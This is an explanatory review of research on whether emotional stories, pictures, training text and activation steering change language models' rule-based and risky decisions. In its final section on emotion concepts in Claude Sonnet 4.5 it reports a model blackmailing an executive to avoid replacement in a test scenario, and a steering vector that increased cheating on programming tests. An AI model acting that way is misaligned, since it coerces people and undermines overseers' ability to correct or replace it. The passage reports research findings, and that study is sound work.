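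The study also included three borderline cases. In one, a student who missed a deadline had finished 40% of an assignment, and the model had to decide whether that was "substantial progress." Emotional stories raised approvals in this case by 8.2 points, the largest shift for any scenario, but the interval (−1.5 to +17.9) includes zero.

This increase came from two models: approvals rose by 50 points in Llama-3-8B and by 36.8 in Grok 4.1 Fast. In the other six models, they fell by about 3.5 points on average. Each model gave only about 20 answers with a story and 20 without. A 50-point difference is hard to attribute to chance, even though it was the largest among 24 combinations of model and scenario, but it needs confirming with more cases. Chun and Elkins likewise treat the result as a hypothesis for a later study.

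The other two borderline cases add little, so the experiment provides very little evidence about rules that require judgment. The loan applicant narrowly met every numerical cutoff, so the rules still settled the decision, and every usable answer was an approval. The triage patient had a heart rate and oxygen level right at the cutoffs and was confused at times. The shift in that case was −0.6 points, but the interval extends about 11 points in each direction.

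### Were the models simply following instructions?

A skeptic could object that the experiment tells models to ignore a story and then finds that they do. Chun and Elkins reply first that such instructions often fail with people, since jurors told to disregard evidence are still influenced by it. That makes the result worth having, but it is less surprising in a model trained to follow instructions than it would be in people.

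Their second reply is that the result held when they removed the instruction to ignore the story. (The main text reports this test for all eight models, but according to an appendix it used only open ones.) But the prompt still contained the rule that made such stories inadmissible. The version that dropped this rule and put the story among the facts answers the objection better. It showed no detectable shift, although its estimate of +2.4 points was the largest in the table above. The standard prompt also instructs the model to decide "strictly according to the rubric," and none of the variations, as described, removes that sentence.

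The third reply concerns a one-line order to approve regardless of the rules, which raised the approval rate from 33.8% to 84.8%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it almost completely. Chun and Elkins take this as evidence that the models don't rigidly follow their rules. But the order is itself an instruction, so the result fits the skeptic's view at least as well, because the models followed instructions and disregarded stories.

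Finally, they point out that other kinds of framing do change models' choices, as in the moral dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues. Those dilemmas had no rule that determined the answer, which may explain the difference.

DeepSeek R1's written reasoning also suggests that explicit rules account for much of the models' resistance to emotional stories. The model typically mentioned the story, dismissed it as irrelevant to the procedure and then applied the rules. A version of Qwen3 8B without instruction training gave unusable answers 68.3% of the time, which shows that instruction training is needed to complete the task. There were too few usable answers to show whether this training also makes a model less influenced by emotional stories.

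The skeptic is probably right about the cause, but the result is still useful because an institution with clear rules would want a model to apply them despite a moving story. The experiment doesn't show that models keep emotion out of their decisions when the rules are vague or absent.

### Legal decisions with more discretion

No independent team appears to have repeated this benchmark, although the main experiment cost only $5.35 in model use. A related paper, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), tested models on reasoning and knowledge questions. Adding a fixed emotional opening usually changed average accuracy only slightly, though the effect varied with the task, model and emotion.

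Few studies have tested models on lending, triage or sentencing decisions that leave real discretion, and the closest evidence comes from other legal decisions. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a hypothetical car accident case that other researchers had written for federal judges. An injured passenger is due $750,000 for pain and other non-economic harm. The model decides whether to apply Nebraska law, which would allow the full amount, or Kansas law, which would cap it at $250,000.

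In half of the runs, the court is in Wyoming, where a strict rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it is in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment takes to be the state where both parties lived. The experiment also makes either the passenger or the driver more sympathetic, for example by changing their occupation from drug dealer to paramedic.

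GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, and did so again when the prompt told it to consider sympathy. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The other six models chose the expected law in 50% to 92% of runs, but none showed a detectable effect of sympathy. If each of them also had 200 runs, a 10-point shift in the least accurate ones could easily have gone undetected.

The amount of discretion did affect some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o followed the strict rule more often than the looser standard. GPT-4.1 always followed the standard and never the rule, which means it always chose the state where the parties lived.

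Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, because it lets a judge weigh the place of the accident and other connections. GPT-5's perfect score under that standard is therefore clearer evidence of consistency than of correctness. They found that GPT-4o and both Llama models tended to avoid the cap on damages, and suggest that the training data may contain the view that such caps are unjust. The passenger's severe injuries might also have influenced these models, but the experiment could not measure their effect because every version of the case described them.

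In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal from a war-crimes conviction. A nonbinding earlier decision favored either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant had either expressed regret and worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and shown no remorse.

GPT-4o upheld the conviction about 22 percentage points less often when the earlier decision favored reversal. It upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction about 6 points more often than the unsympathetic one's, the opposite of what sympathy would be expected to cause, but this difference was not statistically significant. With only 50 runs per defendant, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

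Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no detectable effect. The model often mentioned the defendant's good conduct after the war but wrote that this did not outweigh the crimes. Under the new instruction, however, the earlier decision no longer had a clear effect.

The two defendants differed in more than how sympathetic they were. One was a Croat and the other a Serb, and Posner and Saran note that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence about criminal intent. If GPT-4o had favored the remorseful defendant, irrelevant emotion would not necessarily have been the reason.

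## Does unrelated emotional material change choices that no rule settles?

Unrelated emotional material can change a model's choice when no rule settles it, but the size of the effect varies greatly between experiments. Pleasant pictures made several GPT models more willing to buy a risky stock. In a card game, an angry story had no detectable effect on the average results of four smaller models.

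### A stock, a bond and an unrelated picture

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) gave eight GPT models a repeated choice between a bond and a stock. The bond always pays $3, and the stock gains or loses $10. The stock is equally likely to be good, with a 75% chance of a gain, or bad, with a 25% chance, and its type stays the same for a block of six choices. After each choice, the model sees the stock's result even if it chose the bond, so choosing the stock gives it no extra information.

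If the probability that the stock is good is p, the stock's expected value is 10p − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. At the start p is 0.5, so the stock's expected value is $0. After two gains in a row, p rises to 0.9. The prompt contains no rule about when to buy, and a chooser who likes risk could buy when p is below 0.8 without being inconsistent.

Before each choice, the model receives a picture and describes the past events or memories that the picture brings to mind. Zheng collected 691 pictures, including a marriage proposal, a murder scene, and plain objects such as desks. Ten volunteers rated how negative or positive each picture was, from −2 to +2. The instructions state that the pictures have no connection to the investment. The model then answers "stock" or "bond," is told what the stock paid, and estimates the probability that the stock is good.

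Across 4,800 choices, the models chose the stock more often after more pleasant pictures. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by rating and estimated that each step up raised the share choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. The lowest and highest groups are nine steps apart, so this estimate implies a difference of about 15 points between them. The paper's headline figure of 16.8 points multiplies the estimate by ten instead of nine. In the paper's plot, the share rises from below 40% to about 52%. Compared with neutral pictures, pleasant ones raised the share by 5 or 6 points and unpleasant ones lowered it by about 6.

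The models' probability estimates hardly changed, averaging about 50% in all ten groups and staying close to the correct values. This is partly because the models gave their estimates only after learning the stock's latest payoff, which is strong new evidence. When Zheng asked for the estimate right after the picture, more pleasant pictures raised it by about 0.4 percentage points per step, or 3 to 4 points from the lowest group to the highest. This was still much smaller than the effect on choices.

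The models chose the stock 46% of the time, while someone who calculated the probabilities correctly and bought only when p was above 0.8 would choose it about 21% of the time. Even in a version without pictures, the models' choices differed greatly from what their own estimates implied, so the pictures did not create this mismatch. Pleasant pictures widened it, while unpleasant ones narrowed it and so tended to bring the models closer to the choice with the higher expected value.

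### How the tone of a memory might affect a choice

Zheng proposes that the pictures affect choices through what the model writes about them. A picture of the investor Warren Buffett smiling in front of piles of cash might lead the model to write about good years in the stock market. With that text in the conversation, the model is more likely to buy at a given probability, while a gloomy memory makes it less likely. The emotional material therefore changes how the model turns a belief into a choice but leaves the belief about the same.

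Several results fit this account. When models gave the same probability estimate, they bought the stock more often after a pleasant picture than after an unpleasant one, especially at middling probabilities. The effect was also larger when a model was unsure of its estimate. Each step up in the pictures' ratings raised stock buying by about 3 points when confidence was in the lowest quarter and by about 1 point otherwise.

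The most direct evidence comes from comparing responses to the same picture. When the picture was pleasant, models bought the stock more often if tone-scoring software rated what they wrote about it as more positive. The result for unpleasant pictures was not statistically significant.

Tone may not explain the whole effect, however. Zheng reports that the pictures' ratings no longer predict choices once the analysis accounts for the tone of the text. But Zheng also estimates that each step up in rating raises the tone score by about 0.23, and that each extra point of tone raises stock buying by about 4 points. Tone would then account for about 0.9 points per step, roughly half of the total effect of 1.68 points.

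The comparison between texts also shows only a correlation, because the models wrote the texts themselves. Something earlier in the conversation could make a model both write more cheerfully and buy more stock. The analysis adjusts for the model's previous choice, estimate, earnings and confidence, but other factors could still affect both the text and the choice. A stronger test would replace the model's text with a cheerful or gloomy one chosen at random.

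### Older and newer models

Most of the effect comes from the older models. In the five GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, each step up in rating raised stock buying by 2.4 points, or about 22 points from the lowest group to the highest. In the three GPT-5.4 models, the estimated increase was about 0.3 points per step, or 3 points in all. The average of 15 points describes neither group well. Zheng found a pattern similar to the main result in smaller tests of two other older models, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

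Zheng attributes the difference to the stronger reasoning of the GPT-5 models. That would fit Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models come much closer than conversational models to maximizing expected value. But the GPT-5.4 models also differ from the older models in other ways, so this comparison can't show that reasoning protects them.

### Training on cheerful or gloomy text

Zheng also tested whether emotional training material has a similar effect, using four copies of GPT-4o-mini. Zheng further trained two copies on roughly 5,000 invented financial news items each, one on good news and the other on bad news, and the other two on about 4,000 invented restaurant reviews each, one on positive reviews and the other on negative ones. All four then chose between the stock and the bond, with a new review or news item in place of the picture.

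| Training text | Chose the stock after positive training | Chose the stock after negative training |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 59% | 34% |
| Restaurant reviews | 51% | 42% |

The restaurant result is more surprising, because a good meal has no bearing on whether a stock is good. The effect also appeared in other tasks. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model trained on positive reviews called itself risk-loving in 92 of 100 answers, compared with 23 of 100 for the model trained on negative reviews. When the two models rated the same company headlines from −1 (bad for the stock price) to 1 (good), the positive-review model's average score was −0.08 and the negative-review model's was −0.33.

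These results show that the tone of training text can affect how much risk GPT-4o-mini takes, even when the text is about something else. They are weaker evidence about unrelated material in a prompt, because training changes the model, while a picture only adds to one conversation. The restaurant training also changed the models' probability estimates, so in that case the emotional material affected the models' beliefs as well as how the models acted on them.

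### Would a picture alone be enough?

In the main experiment, the model always wrote emotional text before it chose. Someone who shares a holiday photo and then asks about savings would not normally ask the model to describe its memories first. The version without pictures also removed the writing task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a picture from the effect of writing about it. If most of the effect comes from the writing, it could be much smaller in ordinary conversations.

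Another limit is that some of the pictures concern the stock market, so they may not be entirely irrelevant. They can't explain the whole result, though, because other topics had an effect too:

| Topic of the picture | Choices analyzed | Rise in stock buying per step |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 332 | 3.1 points |
| Financial markets | 527 | 2.2 points |
| Sports | 839 | 1.9 points |
| Other | 1,135 | 1.8 points |
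| Weather | 1,167 | 0.7 points |

The estimated effect is larger for terrorism than for financial pictures, although the terrorism estimate comes from few choices. The paper's text describes the effect of financial pictures as the strongest. The estimate for weather is not significant at the 5% level.

Even an unrelated picture could lead a model to write about money, because the conversation begins with instructions for an investment study. If a model responds to a sunny beach by describing a profitable year, its text, unlike the picture, is relevant to investing. Counting how often the models mentioned markets or money after sports and weather pictures would show whether this matters.

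### Four decks and an angry story

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested emotion in the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists use to study how people learn from wins and losses. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks:

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties | Long-run result |
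|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, smaller | Loss |
| B | $100 | Rare, larger | Loss |
| C | $50 | Frequent, smaller | Profit |
| D | $50 | Rare, larger | Profit |

The player isn't told which decks are good and has to work it out from the results. The usual measure is the net score, the number of cards drawn from the good decks minus the number drawn from the bad ones.

Before the game, the model wrote about 100 words describing an imagined scene that would make it feel a particular emotion, without naming the emotion. In one angry scene, a friend loses a job to someone who contributed nothing, and the employer makes a sarcastic remark. The researchers put the scene into the conversation as the model's answer to "How are you feeling right now?" and then started the game. The model therefore received an emotional story, but no instruction to act angry and no directions about how to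 play.

Ho and colleagues checked that the scenes conveyed the intended emotions. Three people sorted 80 of the scenes into anger, anxiety, sadness and happiness, and were right 95% of the time on average, while language models were right 96% of the time. These checks show that readers can recognize the emotion in the text, but not that the emotion still affects the model many rounds later.

The main test compared games with an angry scene to games with no scene. It covered four models (GPT-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B), each in three setups. Query gave the model a list of past results, ReAct had it write brief reasoning before each draw, and Reflexion had it keep notes on its strategy. Each of the 12 combinations of model and setup played 18 games with the angry scene and 18 with no scene.

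Anger had no consistent effect on the results. Only two of 48 tests were significant at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance.

But the experiment could have missed moderate effects. Ho and colleagues calculated the smallest difference that each combination had an 80% chance of detecting, which ranged from 1.2 to 8.0 points of net score for a block of 20 cards. Moving one draw from a bad deck to a good one changes the score by 2 points, so in the least sensitive combination, anger could have changed three or four of the 20 draws without being detected.

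Profits were lower after an angry scene in 10 of the 12 combinations. The net score over the first 40 cards fell by an average of about 2 points, which is equivalent to one extra draw from a bad deck. This could be chance, particularly because the combinations used the same payoff schedules and so are not independent. A larger experiment could find a small harmful effect of anger.

### When anger did make a difference

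After finding no general effect, Ho and colleagues looked for effects of anger in particular situations. When GPT-oss-20b with strategy notes had drawn mostly from bad decks in the first 20 rounds, it improved less in the next 20 if it had written an angry scene. Qwen3 showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the other two models did not show it clearly.

Anger also affected how soon some models settled on one deck. When given a list of past results, Qwen2.5 began its first run of three choices from the same deck about 11 rounds earlier after an angry scene. In the same setup, anger delayed GPT-oss-20b's first such run. Neither change consistently led to better or worse results later in the game.

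The Qwen2.5 result is hard to attribute to chance. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if anger had no effect, is 0.0003, which is small even after allowing for the 12 combinations. The other results need confirming in a new experiment, because the researchers looked for them only after the main test showed no effect.

None of these results isolates the effect of anger, because the comparison games had no added scene. An unemotional story of the same length might also have made Qwen2.5 settle on a deck sooner.

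### Why accuracy doesn't measure choice

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* added a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I feel like crying over this mess," before each question in six benchmarks. These fixed openings usually changed average accuracy only slightly. The benchmarks cover school mathematics, general reasoning, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations, and their questions have correct answers.

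On the mathematics questions, placing an emotional sentence before the question changed accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points across four models and six emotions. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little difference on the medical questions. The effects varied most on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt.

Rewriting the mathematics questions themselves lowered accuracy much more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. If a test mixes emotional language into a paraphrase, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of the paraphrase for an effect of emotion.

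Emotional material that barely affects a model's accuracy may still affect its choices. A mathematics question gives the model a strong reason to prefer one answer, much as a credit score below a cutoff gives it a strong reason to refuse a loan. In a choice between a bond and a stock, the reasons on each side may be nearly balanced, so a small influence can change the outcome. There is also no correct attitude to risk, so the choice can't be scored as right or wrong. In Zheng's results, the pictures changed how often the models bought the stock but had no significant effect on their scores in tests of mathematics, reasoning and grammar.

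Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* describes a small program trained to pick one of the six emotions for each question. Picking this way usually gave higher accuracy than the average from using one emotion for every question, which suggests that different emotional sentences help with different questions. But the paper did not test the method with six unemotional sentences. Choosing among any set of varied openings might also raise accuracy, so the improvement may have little to do with emotion.

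### Anxiety scores are not decisions

Earlier work suggested that emotional prompts could have broad effects. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, found that anxiety-inducing text changed models' scores on an anxiety questionnaire. It also increased biases such as racism and ageism on an existing benchmark, with larger increases from text that induced more anxiety. According to Ho and colleagues, the same work found that anxiety led to more exploration in a game with two options and unknown payoffs. These results helped start the research on emotion in prompts, but they come from 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones.

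In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) measured only questionnaire answers. They gave GPT-4 first-person accounts of traumatic events, such as a car accident or an ambush, before each item of a standard anxiety questionnaire. The model rated statements like "I am tense" from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. Its average score was 30.8 without a story and 67.8 after a traumatic one. Adding a relaxation exercise after the story lowered the average to 44.4.

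Neutral text raised the score less than any of the traumatic stories did, so extra text alone doesn't explain the rise. But the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would make different decisions after reading a traumatic story. A model that has just read a frightening first-person account may rate "I am tense" highly because that answer fits the account. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the questionnaire scores and leave effects on tasks such as medical decisions to future research.

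### Combining emotion with gain and loss wording

None of these experiments varies both the irrelevant emotional context and the gain or loss wording. The stock in Zheng's experiment can gain or lose money, but the prompt always describes it the same way. Ho and colleagues wrote versions of their game about treasure chests, investments and medical treatments, but these differ in setting, not in gain or loss wording. The results therefore can't show whether a sad or angry passage makes a model more sensitive to framing.

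A test would need four versions of each problem, combining gain or loss wording with an emotional passage or a neutral control. Researchers would measure how much choices differ between gain and loss wording with each passage, then compare the two differences.

A larger framing gap wouldn't necessarily mean that emotion had made the model more sensitive to wording. Suppose that with a neutral passage, a model chooses the safe option 90% of the time under gain wording and 50% under loss wording. A sad passage then lowers the safe option's score relative to the gamble's by 0.8 under both wordings. At a temperature of 1, the shares fall to about 80% and 31%, and the gap grows from 40 to 49 points. It grows only because the same change in score moves a percentage less near 100% than near 50%. Researchers should therefore compare log-odds as well as percentages.

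### Why the results differ

The results from the stock task and the card game may conflict less than they seem to, because Ho and colleagues could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Zheng found. In Zheng's experiment, unpleasant pictures lowered stock buying by about 6 points compared with neutral ones. An effect of that size in the card game would change about 1.2 draws in a block of 20, or 2.4 points of net score. Only two of the 12 combinations had an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. In one of those two, the model scored exactly zero in every neutral game, so it apparently wasn't learning which decks were good. The comparison between the experiments is rough because the tasks differ.

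The timing of the emotional material also differed. In the stock task, the model saw a new picture and wrote about it just before every choice. In the card game, it wrote one scene at the start, and a growing record of wins and losses then gave it better reasons to pick one deck over another. Pictures had a clear effect on probability estimates in the stock task only when the estimate came right after the picture. The short sentences in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* also came just before the question, but they expressed the user's feelings and the model did not have to write about them.

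Differences between models matter too, but capability alone can't explain the pattern. The pictures affected the GPT-5.4 models much less than they did older GPT models, which suggests that more capable models resist irrelevant emotion better. If so, the small models in the card game should have been easy to influence, yet they showed no clear average effect. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one model the stock task with and without the writing step, and vary the time between the picture and the choice.

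## What happens when a model is told to feel an emotion, or its activations are altered?

Telling a model to act afraid can almost stop it from gambling, while adding a "fear" vector to its activations tends to make it somewhat more cautious. Neither result shows how an unrelated frightening passage would affect the same choice.

A user who writes "pretend that you are feeling fear" has told the model how to behave. The emotion is then relevant to the task, and a model that chooses cautiously may just be following the instruction. The angry scenes in Ho and colleagues' card game and the pictures in Zheng's stock task came with no instruction to act on an emotion.

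In activation steering, researchers change a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations. This requires no written request either, but it also bypasses the text or image that would normally carry the emotion. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) also treats emotion prompting and emotion steering as separate methods.

### Measuring caution with a choice rule

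In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested emotional prompts and steering on the same decisions. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, and they also tested Qwen3-8B and versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo3. They prompted the model to pretend to be a person feeling an emotion such as fear, and listed statements for it to express, such as worrying that bad things will happen. For steering, they derived a vector for each emotion from labeled texts and added it to the activations at certain layers, much as Hwang and colleagues did with values. They also varied the vector's strength.

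In the main task, the model chose between a sure sum S and a gamble that paid G with probability p and otherwise nothing. One such choice is $100 for certain or a 40% chance of $275. The gamble's expected value was always 5% to 15% above or below the sure sum. Tak and colleagues then fitted this rule to the choices:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τΔ + b)), where Δ = pG − S

Δ is the gamble's advantage in expected value, and τ measures how strongly the choice depends on Δ. A positive b pushes the model toward the gamble and a negative b toward the sure sum, regardless of the payoffs. The table shows how likely four hypothetical choosers are to gamble.

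| Chooser | τ | b | Gamble worth $4 less | Equal | Gamble worth $4 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | 1 | 0 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Wants $3 extra to take a risk | 1 | −3 | 0.1% | 5% | 73% |
| Hardly notices the payoffs | 0.1 | 0 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Never gambles | 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Fear could make a model that chooses by expected value take a gamble only when it is worth at least $3 more on average than the sure option, or it could make the model refuse every gamble. Both changes would count as more caution, but in the second case the payoffs no longer affect the model's choices.

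A fuller version of the rule replaces Δ with w(p)G^ρ − S^ρ. The exponent ρ works like the 0.88 in prospect theory, so a chooser with ρ below 1 avoids risk. The function w(p) = e^−β(−ln p)^α gives the decision weights. A larger β lowers the weight on every probability, and α changes the shape of the curve. When both are 1, each weight equals the stated probability.

### Fear, anger and gambling

With thinking on and no induced emotion, Qwen3-4B took the gamble almost only when the gamble had the higher expected value. It used the stated probabilities with little distortion, and ρ was close to 1. Ge and colleagues found similar results for other reasoning models.

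Telling the model to feel fear nearly ended gambling across the whole range of payoffs, even when the prompt asked for only mild fear. Telling it to feel anger increased gambling, including on gambles worth less than the sure sum. Studies of people also tend to find that fear discourages risk and anger encourages it, but fear had a stronger effect on the model, since frightened people don't usually refuse every gamble.

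Steering moved Qwen3-4B's choices in the same directions but by less, and the model still gambled more when the gamble was better. As Tak and colleagues increased the strength of the fear vector, ρ fell smoothly from about 0.95 to about 0.8. If the model doesn't over- or underweight probabilities, that lowers the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of $100 from about $48 to about $42.

These smaller effects were also less reliable. At high steering strengths, Qwen3-4B's choices depended less on expected value. Results also varied between models. In the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, for example, prompts separated the fitted value curves more cleanly than steering did.

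### Possible losses and unknown odds

To measure loss aversion, Tak and colleagues offered coin tosses with a possible gain and a possible loss of $5 to $14 each. They fitted a similar logistic rule with separate weights for the gain and the loss. The ratio of the loss weight to the gain weight, λ, is how many extra dollars of possible gain make up for one more dollar of possible loss.

Without induced emotion, Qwen3-4B weighted losses about the same as gains (a loss-aversion coefficient, λ, of about 1). Stronger fear steering raised λ to about 1.5, still below the 2.25 estimated for people. In the main analysis, steering mostly added an "entry fee," a minimum extra gain the model required before risking any loss.

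When told to feel fear, the model refused every toss, including a chance to win $14 or lose $5. Its loss aversion can't be estimated, because the data don't show how large a possible win it would need to accept. The result is no more informative than if the model had been told never to gamble.

The results for ambiguity (unknown probabilities) are less orderly. Given a choice between an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls and one with an unknown mix and the same prize, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred the known urn. This is consistent with its usual sensitivity to expected value, because the two urns have the same expected value for someone with no reason to expect more of either kind of ball.

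In people, sadness can weaken the preference for known odds over unknown ones. Steering Qwen3-4B's activations toward sadness also weakened this preference, especially when the prize was large, but telling the model to feel sad slightly strengthened it. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically on this task. The conversational version of Olmo3-7B mostly picked options by their position in the list, which made it look neutral at first.

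Inducing emotion did not consistently make the models behave like people. On average, Qwen3-4B named a price of $5.17 for selling everyday objects and $7.89 for buying them, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Neither method of inducing emotion reliably changed this. Steering the model towards anger made it recommend more welfare assistance, whereas angry people tend to recommend less. But sadness led it to give more money away and reject more unfair offers, as it does in people. Tak and colleagues point out that the unfair-offer game is so widely studied that the human results may be in the training data.

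### Acting out an emotion

The written reasoning in the paper's appendices suggests that emotional prompts work largely because models comply with the instruction. In one moral question, option A saves one life for certain, while option B has a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. Option B saves at least three people, so even someone terrified of risk has no reason to prefer A.

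Under the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B calculated that B saves 3.5 lives on average and identified it as the better answer. It then wrote that it was supposed to pretend to be afraid and that "the answer should reflect that," and chose A. Qwen3-8B was offered a choice of $20 or $30. Under an anger prompt, it reasoned about how an angry person might react and answered that it was indifferent. With anger steering, it chose the $30.

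These examples show that an emotional prompt can lead a model to use a belief about how frightened or angry people choose as a premise for its own decision. They are selected examples, so they aren't evidence of how often models reason this way.

Steered reasoning contains emotional language but doesn't mention any instruction. With a fear vector, Qwen3-8B wrote "I'm shaking" while choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. Its reasoning also drifted from the question, repeated a line from the prompt several times and raised the possibility that it was meant to pick the worse option. It chose the $100, which confusion explains at least as well as caution does. The steering strength was 100, at the top of the range Tak and colleagues had selected for this model.

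They also steered only the thinking and not the final answer. In several tasks, the results were broadly similar to those from steering both, so much of the vector's effect on choices seems to pass through the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

### How reasoning can increase both consistency and sensitivity

Tak and colleagues tested whether models' preferences obey four requirements of expected utility theory. One test swaps the order of two options to see whether the choice stays the same. Another checks whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Models scored higher with thinking on, and induced emotion lowered their scores only modestly.

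When the models answered without thinking first, their choices often hardly depended on the payoffs, and emotional prompts and vectors had less consistent effects. The paper concludes that the same mechanisms that make a model more rational also make it more sensitive to induced emotion.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Consistency concerns choices made under the same instruction, while sensitivity concerns how choices change when the instruction changes. A model that always followed expected value in an ordinary prompt, but always took the sure sum when told to act afraid, would be consistent under each instruction and extremely sensitive to the difference between them. Reasoning helps a model connect its answer to the contents of the prompt, which include both the probabilities and the request to act afraid.

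The small drop in the consistency scores may understate the effect of emotion, because two of the four tests told the model to maximize its monetary gain, which limited how much an emotion could affect its choices. The claim about sensitivity also has exceptions. With thinking on, neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much Qwen3-4B relied on stereotypes, and emotional prompts often had weak effects on Olmo3's judgments of legal blame.

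The claim also doesn't extend to unrelated emotion, since Zheng's pictures affected the newer GPT models less than the older ones. A capable reasoning model might follow an instruction to act afraid and still be unaffected by a frightening picture unrelated to the choice.

### Finding a direction for risk

Researchers can also steer risky choices without using emotion. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, a new random gamble replaced the rejected one, so gambles the model preferred tended to remain for more rounds. From these choices they estimated how strongly the model preferred each gamble, then fitted a regression to predict those preferences from the model's activations. They used the regression coefficients as the steering vector.

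Adding this vector made the model more willing to gamble, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The test used four classic problems, such as a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The vector also changed how risky the model rated 150 everyday actions and how it wrote about them. With the vector added, the model described stealing cable television as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts.

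A second vector, taken from the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety," barely affected choices. A direction that represents the idea of risk therefore does not necessarily control risk-taking, and the same could be true of fear. The comparison tends to overstate every vector's effect somewhat, because Zhu and colleagues chose each vector's best layer using the same four problems on which they reported the results.

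In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) altered the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it judged from photographs whether buildings were unsafe after an earthquake. Without any change, the model flagged 27% of the 37 unsafe buildings. Adding a fear direction to the activations, derived from emotional scenes that showed no structural damage, raised the share to 76%. A random direction of the same length and a happiness direction had no significant effect, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to cause the increase. Tak and colleagues report no test with random directions.

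The fear direction made the model flag buildings on less evidence, but did not help it tell safe buildings from unsafe ones. The published statistics imply that false alarms rose from none to 10 among the 28 buildings that should not have been flagged. This resembles Zheng's finding that pictures changed choices much more than beliefs, although Zhou's model received an added vector rather than a frightening picture before each decision. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only 65 buildings.

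Results from strategic games are less consistent. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models with vectors derived from descriptions of emotional events. The models' choices shifted, but often unstably, and sometimes in the opposite direction to people's. To check the vectors, Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time and asked Qwen2.5 models which emotion they felt. At a steering strength of 1, the anger vector made anger the most probable answer in 20 of 88 layers, while the fear vector made fear the most probable answer in none. The games used similar strengths but steered a third of the layers at once, so this check doesn't settle whether the fear vector worked in the games. It does show that we can't tell what a vector does from its label alone.

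### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of emotion inside a model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Claude's maker Anthropic, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, conveying the emotion without naming it. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the model's activations for that emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in neutral conversations.

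In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities while researchers used emotion vectors to steer its activations on the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo score by 212 points, enough to raise an even chance of being chosen to about 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points, enough to cut an even chance to about 15%. Across 35 vectors, the effects closely followed each emotion's earlier correlation with the model's preferences (r = 0.85), so general disruption from steering can't explain them.

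The vectors also affected more consequential choices. In a fictional scenario, the model learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector also reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

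These experiments show that the vectors can change the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues do not conclude that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

The label "emotion" is open to dispute. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may instead reflect how the model represents its situation. A story about a desperate person usually also describes someone with few options left, so a vector derived from such stories could represent either. Peiris notes that the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more on programming tests without making its writing sound desperate. I find that weak evidence, because a representation of an emotion could affect what a model does without affecting its tone. I find the broader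 objection harder to dismiss. If a "fear" vector partly represents danger, adding it is like giving the model a false but relevant fact, and caution would be a sensible response.

### From an added vector to an ordinary passage

An irrelevant emotional passage could change a model's choice through an emotion vector only if it activated the vector, and the activation lasted until the choice and was strong enough to change the answer. The steering experiments test only how a vector affects the answer, often at strengths that an ordinary passage might never produce.

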